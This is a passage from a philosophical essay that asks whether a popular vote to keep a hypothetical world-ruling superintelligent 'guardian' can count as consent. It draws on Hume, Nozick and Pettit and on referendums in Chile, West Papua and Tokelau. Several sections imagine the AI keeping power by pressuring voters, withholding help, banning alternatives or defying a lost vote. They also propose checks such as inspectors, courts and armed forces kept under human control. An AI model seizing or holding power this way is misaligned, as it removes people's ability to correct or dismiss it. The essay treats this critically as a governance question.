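4. Therefore a vote to keep the guardian is not consent.

The argument implies that people could freely consent to a useless guardian, because they would lose nothing by refusing it, but could not freely consent to one that had ended disease. That is an odd result, so at least one of the argument's steps probably needs revising.

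### The man carried aboard asleep

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* attacks the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't simply leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man would drown if he left, so staying doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

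Everyone born after the launch of a worldwide guardian would be in this man's position, with nowhere outside its rule to go. Their obedience would therefore be very weak evidence that they consent. Hume also imagines a usurper whose troops keep such good order that nobody complains about him for ten or twelve years. When the old prince returns with an army, the people greet him with joy.

Voting to keep the guardian is different from merely continuing to live under it. Hume says that implied consent is possible only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and a referendum gives people a real choice. But Hume also describes a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Letting him vote between those two options would not make his consent much freer, and the same would be true of a referendum if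 ending the guardian meant disaster.

A patient with a burst appendix also faces death if she refuses surgery, yet we still treat her consent as valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Thomas Hobbes went further and held that agreements made out of fear are valid, at least when people need to make them to save their lives and no sovereign prohibits them. That would bind a traveller who promised a robber a ransom, which is hard to accept.

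The patient and the sleeping man both face death if they refuse, but the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis, while somebody did carry the man aboard. If the captain carried him aboard, or if he sails past every harbour, a vote in the captain's favour should not bind the passengers. If he rescued them from a wreck and is heading for the nearest port, they can freely agree to his command until they arrive. A better version of the first step is that agreement is not consent when the party seeking it has wrongfully made refusal intolerable or is wrongfully keeping it so.

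Hume would not have been troubled if a government failed this test. He called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it had existed so rarely that governments must have some other justification as well. A guardian could likewise claim that its protection justifies its rule, but it could then no longer claim that people had authorized it.

### Threats and warnings

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells workers that the factory will close if they form a union. The employer is warning them if a union would bankrupt the firm, but threatening them if he would close a profitable factory just to stop them.

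A danger that exists regardless of the guardian is like the bankruptcy. Terrorists who want to release a virus do not work for the guardian, and it does not wrong people by truthfully telling them that the terrorists exist. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that almost all theorists think only a person or a group can coerce, not mere circumstances.

Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning offers one day to skip the beating if the slave does him a service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Alan Wertheimer turned the moral comparison into a two-part test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A proposal coerces someone if it would both leave them worse off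 than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights, and give them no reasonable choice but to give in.

Whether the guardian is threatening voters depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is what usually happens, any talk of losing protection would sound like a threat after 50 years of the guardian's rule. Under Wertheimer's test, the baseline is what the guardian owes people. It does not owe them protection forever if they dismiss it, but if its mandate promises a two-year handover, it owes them one. It may therefore warn voters that the risk of a plague will rise even after a careful handover, but it is threatening them if it says that it will switch off its detectors on election night.

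Joel Feinberg thought that offers could coerce too. In his example, which Kiener recounts, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness, but the mother has no acceptable alternative. A guardian would resemble the millionaire if it could safely give human agencies its vaccine recipes but would share them only if it stayed in power. The mandate should therefore require the guardian to share any help that doesn't depend on its rule. Voters would then risk losing only the protection that requires worldwide power.

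### If the mandate forbids the alternatives

David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job at starvation wages. The job would improve the person's situation, as an ordinary offer does. Zimmerman still counts the offer as coercive if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats and the person would have done better by leaving.

A mandate could have a similar effect. Suppose a league of weaker AI systems, each controlled by a different group of countries, might protect people without a single ruler, but the mandate forbids it. The values below are invented.

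| Situation | Value to people |
|---|---|
| Life under the guardian | 100 |
| Life before the launch | 60 |
| Life after the guardian leaves suddenly | 20 |
| Life under the league, if it works poorly | 75 |
| Life under the league, if it works well | 110 |

On Zimmerman's test, the ban makes the vote coercive if the league would be worth 110, but not if it would be worth 75, since people would then choose the guardian anyway. In both cases, voters choose between keeping the guardian, worth 100, and ending it, worth 20. Nearly all of them will vote to keep it, so no one can tell from the result whether the ban has deprived them of something better.

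The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over coercive offers may be partly verbal, because the coercion seems to lie in stopping the boats. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about marriage. According to the encyclopedia's history of the subject, he thought that a law giving a wife's earnings to her husband, and compelling her to live with him, was some reason to regard everything she did as coerced. The law had to change, because changing her answer to any particular question would not have helped much.

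Some bans may be justified. If the league had a serious chance of producing a hostile AI, people would have no right to build it, and by Wertheimer's test the guardian would not coerce them by stopping it. But whether the vote was free would then depend largely on the guardian's own evidence of that danger. Human inspectors should therefore review the ban before each vote, and researchers should be able to study the alternatives on paper even if building them is banned.

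Dependence raises a different problem. In the table, people lose 80 units of value if the guardian leaves suddenly. Half of that is the benefit it brought, and the other half is a fall from the pre-launch level of 60 to 20, because nobody remembers how to live without it. People who welcomed its help, knowing that their own skills would fade, bear some responsibility for that fall, but their grandchildren bear none. The guardian is most at fault if it could have kept human agencies in practice but let them decay. If a handover restored life to its pre-launch level, people who voted to end the guardian would still lose the benefit it brought, but they would not lose anything more because of their dependence.

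### When people are content

The argument so far concerns people who would like to refuse but would lose too much by doing so. Others might never want to refuse, because they have adjusted their wishes to what they can have. Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argued that men wanted women to obey willingly, and so raised girls to believe that submission was part of their nature. A guardian that taught children for 50 years could produce the same willingness without intending to.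 A girl who grew up with sensors in every street and locked biology laboratories might never think of becoming a virologist, and might vote cheerfully to keep the arrangement that prevented it.

This objection is too broad because it can discredit any contented voter. People who grew up in a democracy have also adjusted to it. If we attribute every vote for the guardian to adaptation and every vote against it to insight, no evidence could show that people accept its rule.

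Uma Narayan criticized the habit of treating women who accept restrictive customs as either dupes or prisoners. Her examples included veiled women in Old Delhi who could list the benefits and drawbacks of their way of life and had accepted it as a compromise. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people with adaptive preferences usually still make their own choices. She asks whether a preference conflicts with their basic well-being, whether bad conditions produced it, and whether better conditions would change it. She thinks outsiders who suspect all three should talk to the people concerned and help to widen their options instead of overruling them.

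Overruling contented voters would be a poor way to defend their freedom, because someone would have to decide what they would want if they had grown up differently. That would still rely on predicted consent, with philosophers making the prediction instead of the guardian.

Elster's account suggests a test. If people want something only because they can't have anything else, their preference should change when their options do. Officials could invite 10,000 randomly chosen people to spend two years in a region that has taken back most of the guardian's powers. If 90 percent supported the guardian before going and 88 percent afterwards, adaptation would probably explain little of its support. A fall to 50 percent would be good reason to doubt the worldwide result. But people who accept the invitation may be unusually adventurous, and two years may be too short to learn a new way of life.

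### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's objection applies even to people who chose the guardian freely. He imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him, so he has to stay in the master's favour. Pettit calls this domination, and he defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will.

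Consent does not remove domination, because a man who freely sells himself into slavery still has a master. Control over the master might remove it, because if the slaves can dismiss him whenever they like, he depends on their favour too.

Nozick's "Tale of the Slave" casts doubt on whether a vote to keep the guardian is free consent. A master who owns 10,000 slaves gradually treats them better, until he lets all but one of them vote on what all the slaves must do. The last slave eventually gets a vote too, and Nozick asks at which step the story stopped being about a slave. A person who votes to end the guardian's rule and loses stays under it, because only the majority can dismiss it. Pettit requires more than a majority vote. As Rost notes, he requires citizens to have "equally shared control" over those in power. That includes an equal vote, but between votes people would also need courts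 where a single person could challenge what the guardian had done to her and win.

Voters have less control over the guardian if they can't judge its work. Imagine that the slaves can dismiss their master but only he can read the plantation's accounts. They can punish him for beatings, which they feel, but not for theft, which they never discover. If Rost is right that people cannot judge a superintelligence, voters would be in the same position.

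Even so, the slaves can dismiss the master without the accounts, since they need no reason, and that power alone may make him more careful. But they control only whether he rules, and he can still do as he likes where they can't see. The vote therefore protects people much better from open abuse than from hidden abuse. Inspectors would extend that protection to whatever they can check.

A further difficulty is that a superintelligence could probably defy the vote if it chose to. People have real control if its builders made it unable to want to disobey, but if it obeys only out of kindness, their power to dismiss it is a favour it grants them. They can't easily tell which is true.

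### Chile in 1988

Military rulers have held votes on whether they should stay, and a few have lost. General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a 1973 coup. His 1980 constitution made him president for eight years. The junta, made up of the commanders of the armed forces and the national police, would then name one candidate for voters to accept or reject, and it named Pinochet. This was a renewal vote, because a majority for "No" meant open elections the following year.

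Chilean voters had approved that constitution in a 1980 referendum that was neither free nor fair. According to Swissinfo's *What Chile's 1988 referendum can teach democrats today*, the ballot put "Yes" inside the national emblem, and in some places far more people voted than were eligible. There was no voter register. By the 1988 referendum there was one, and opponents could campaign and run their own count.

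Merloe describes the campaign in *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship*. He advises the National Democratic Institute, an American organization that gave the "No" side money and experts, so his account is not neutral. Volunteers helped get more than 92 percent of eligible Chileans registered. For 27 days each side had 15 minutes of free television a day, and the "No" broadcasts aired late at night. They were cheerful and professional, used the slogan that joy was coming, and became very popular. The government had most of the other media and warned of a return to chaos.

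The broadcasts seem to have affected the vote. Boas compared similar voters using survey data and found that the "No" advertising made people more likely to vote against Pinochet, while the "Yes" advertising had no discernible effect. In *Can television bring down a dictator?*, González and Prem (2018) also found that exposure to television increased the opposition's vote, by more than comparable campaigns have in democracies.

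"No" won with 56 percent of the valid votes, and about 97 percent of registered voters took part. On the night of 5 October, the official count stalled with "Yes" ahead. But the "No" campaign had set out to post watchers at all 22,247 polling tables and was adding up copies of the results, while a nonpartisan committee was projecting the outcome from a sample of about a tenth of the tables. Both groups had backup generators, which they needed when the power failed.

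Pinochet did not want to accept the result. A CIA informant had reported him as saying, "I am not leaving, no matter what," according to the National Security Archive (2018), which published the American files. He wanted disorder as a pretext, but the police refused an order to lift the cordon that kept crowds off the capital's streets. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a raw intelligence report, says that he then asked the junta for emergency powers to have the armed forces seize the capital. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, had already told reporters that "No" appeared to have won, and he and the other junta members refused.

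Pinochet left because other military and police commanders would not help him stay, and because independent counts had made the true result hard to deny. A guardian has no fellow commanders who could refuse to help it. If it controls all the world's armed robots, only its own design can make it accept defeat, unless the mandate leaves some armed force under human control.

### Does a vote to end the guardian show more than a vote to keep it?

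Nearly all the unfairness in Chile favoured Pinochet. Late-night broadcasts, a friendly press and fear of the army would all have raised the "Yes" vote, so the "No" victory is convincing. If "Yes" had won 56 percent under the same rules, nobody could have been sure what Chileans wanted.

The same reasoning suggests that a vote to end the guardian's rule is better evidence of what the voter wants than a vote to keep it, because dependence, habit and fear all favour keeping it. Suppose half of voters want to end its rule, but fear leads 40 percent of them to vote to keep it, while 5 percent of its supporters vote to end it by mistake or in protest. Then 92 percent of the votes to end its rule reflect what the voter wants, compared with 70 percent of the votes to keep it. At those rates, 64 percent of voters would want to end the guardian's rule even if it won by 60 to 40.

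Medical ethics has a similar asymmetry. A doctor needs a patient's informed agreement to operate, but has to stop if a competent patient refuses, even for a poor reason.

There are good reasons to doubt that votes to end the guardian are more reliable than votes to keep it. Voting against one's own comfort risks almost nothing when eight billion people vote, because a single ballot will not decide the result. People who are sure that the guardian will win can vote against it to express annoyance. If 30 percent of its real supporters did that, only 67 percent of the votes to end it would reflect what the voter wanted, compared with 64 percent of the votes to keep it, and the difference would almost disappear. A sincere vote to end the guardian may also be a mistake, if its success has misled the voter about the danger. The comparison with medicine is weak here too, since a patient who refuses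 an operation does not cancel everyone else's.

The asymmetry seems strong enough to affect how long a result should last, but not strong enough to justify a lower threshold for ending the guardian's rule. If the guardian wins, the result should authorize it only until the next scheduled vote, because it may have won through pressure on voters. If it loses, the result should bind it at once, subject to the confirming vote.

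### West Papua and Tokelau

Indonesia took over administration of western New Guinea in 1963, under an agreement with the Netherlands that promised the inhabitants an act of self-determination in which all adults could take part. In 1969 the Indonesian authorities instead assembled just over a thousand selected delegates to speak for roughly 800,000 people. All of the delegates chose Indonesia, in public and under heavy military pressure. The UN representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, reported reservations about how freely people had been able to speak, move and assemble. The General Assembly took note of the outcome anyway.

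A guardian could select delegates much as West Papua's were selected and call them a citizens' assembly. An assembly is a fair sample only if its members are drawn by a lottery that the ruler does not control, and West Papua's delegates were not chosen that way.

Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, voted under a much gentler ruler, New Zealand, which supported its move to self-government in free association. Tokelau would have run its own affairs and kept its links with New Zealand. The change needed two thirds of the valid votes. It won 60 percent in 2006 and 64 percent in 2007, when its 446 votes out of 692 were 16 short of the threshold.

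UN observers watched both of Tokelau's referendums, and voters had no reason to fear soldiers. Voters also expected to keep New Zealand's aid and citizenship, although some doubted that the aid would last. The votes against changing the territory's status are therefore better evidence of what people wanted than the unanimous decision in West Papua. But New Zealand kept the territory even though 64 percent voted for change in the second referendum, because change required two-thirds. A guardian that survived in the same way would be within its mandate, but the result would not be consent.

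Under General Assembly Resolution 1541, adopted in 1960, a territory can enter free association only if its people choose it freely, through informed and democratic processes. They must also be able to determine their internal constitution without outside interference and to change the territory's status later by democratic means. The freedom to change status later would help Hume's sleeping passenger most, because it gives people who never chose an arrangement a chance to leave it. For territories that join another state outright, the resolution also calls for impartial procedures and universal adult suffrage.

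### A guardian that wins with 97 percent

These cases suggest signs that observers could check before deciding how much a vote to keep the guardian should count. A guardian in its thirtieth year might, for instance, win 97 percent of the vote in a high-turnout referendum on whether to end it.

| Sign of a free vote | Where it comes from | What observers find |
|---|---|---|
| All adults vote individually and in secret | West Papua | Yes, as far as inspectors can tell |
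| Opponents can reach the public and suffer no penalty | Chile | Yes, though few people joined them |
| People the ruler does not control count the votes | Chile | Yes |
| Somebody other than the ruler can enforce a defeat | Chile | No, the guardian holds nearly all armed force |
| Voters can decide again later | Resolution 1541 | Yes, in ten years |
| People have a tested way to live without the ruler | Hume's passenger | No, the last partial handover failed |
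| The ruler does not block better alternatives | Zimmerman's island | Unknown, because the mandate bans research on them |
| Support holds up among people who depend on it least | Elster's fox | Yes, 91 percent in the region with the fewest services |

A landslide for the guardian would itself be suspicious. Penadés and Velasco (2024) note in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* that dictators almost never lose plebiscites and usually win by overwhelming majorities. They also found that dictatorships that hold plebiscites tend to last longer. A victory leads opponents to hide their views and makes it harder for them to act together. Hume noticed a similar problem among people living under a usurper, many of whom may wish for his fall without knowing that others do too. Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe examined 162 referendums in autocratic and unfree states between 1800 and 2012,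 and found that "yes" votes of 99 percent tended to occur in autocracies with high ethnic diversity. More recently, Guinea's 2025 referendum passed with about 90 percent of the vote, and ZDA's *World of Referendums* describes opposition boycotts and severe restrictions on the media.

People can freely vote to keep a protector. In 2013 the Falkland Islanders voted by 1,513 to 3 to remain a British overseas territory, and international observers judged the vote free and fair. The islanders had a strong reason to want a protector, since Argentina had invaded in 1982.

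A rough calculation can combine the size of the majority with other signs of whether the vote was free. Suppose that free and unfree votes are equally likely, and that 2 percent of free votes and 40 percent of unfree ones produce a majority of 97 percent or more. A majority that large lowers the chance that the vote was free from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If 90 percent of free votes and 10 percent of unfree ones have independent counting, finding it raises the chance to 31 percent. A second sign of equal strength, such as open opposition, would raise it to 80 percent. This assumes that the signs are independent, but they may not be, because a guardian capable of staging one might stage them all.

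The 97 percent in the table is decent evidence that people prefer the guardian to losing it without a working replacement. The 91 percent in the least dependent region makes adaptation a less likely explanation. But the failed handover and the ban on research mean that voters did not choose the guardian over the best life they could have had without it. Swissinfo also reports political scientist Robin Gut's view that votes under a dictatorship can never be fair, because a fair vote requires the rule of law and freedom of assembly, expression and the press. If he is right, courts and newspapers independent of the guardian matter more than anything that happens on polling day.

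If 8 billion people voted, 240 million of them voted to end the guardian's rule. Even a perfectly free vote would not mean they had consented to it. Hume observed that in the English revolution of 1688 a majority of seven hundred people decided the succession for nearly ten million, and everyone who refused the new king faced punishment. The outvoted 240 million had an equal say, which is a reason to respect the result, but they still need courts that will hear their complaints.

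If some signs of free consent are missing, officials would do better to shorten the guardian's next term from ten years to three than to annul the vote. Annulling it would change nothing under an ending vote, and under a renewal vote it would remove a guardian that 97 percent of voters had just asked to keep. During those three years, human agencies would have to pass a handover test, researchers could study the alternatives, and a court could transfer some of the armed robots to human control. People would then vote again, when refusing the guardian would be more tolerable.
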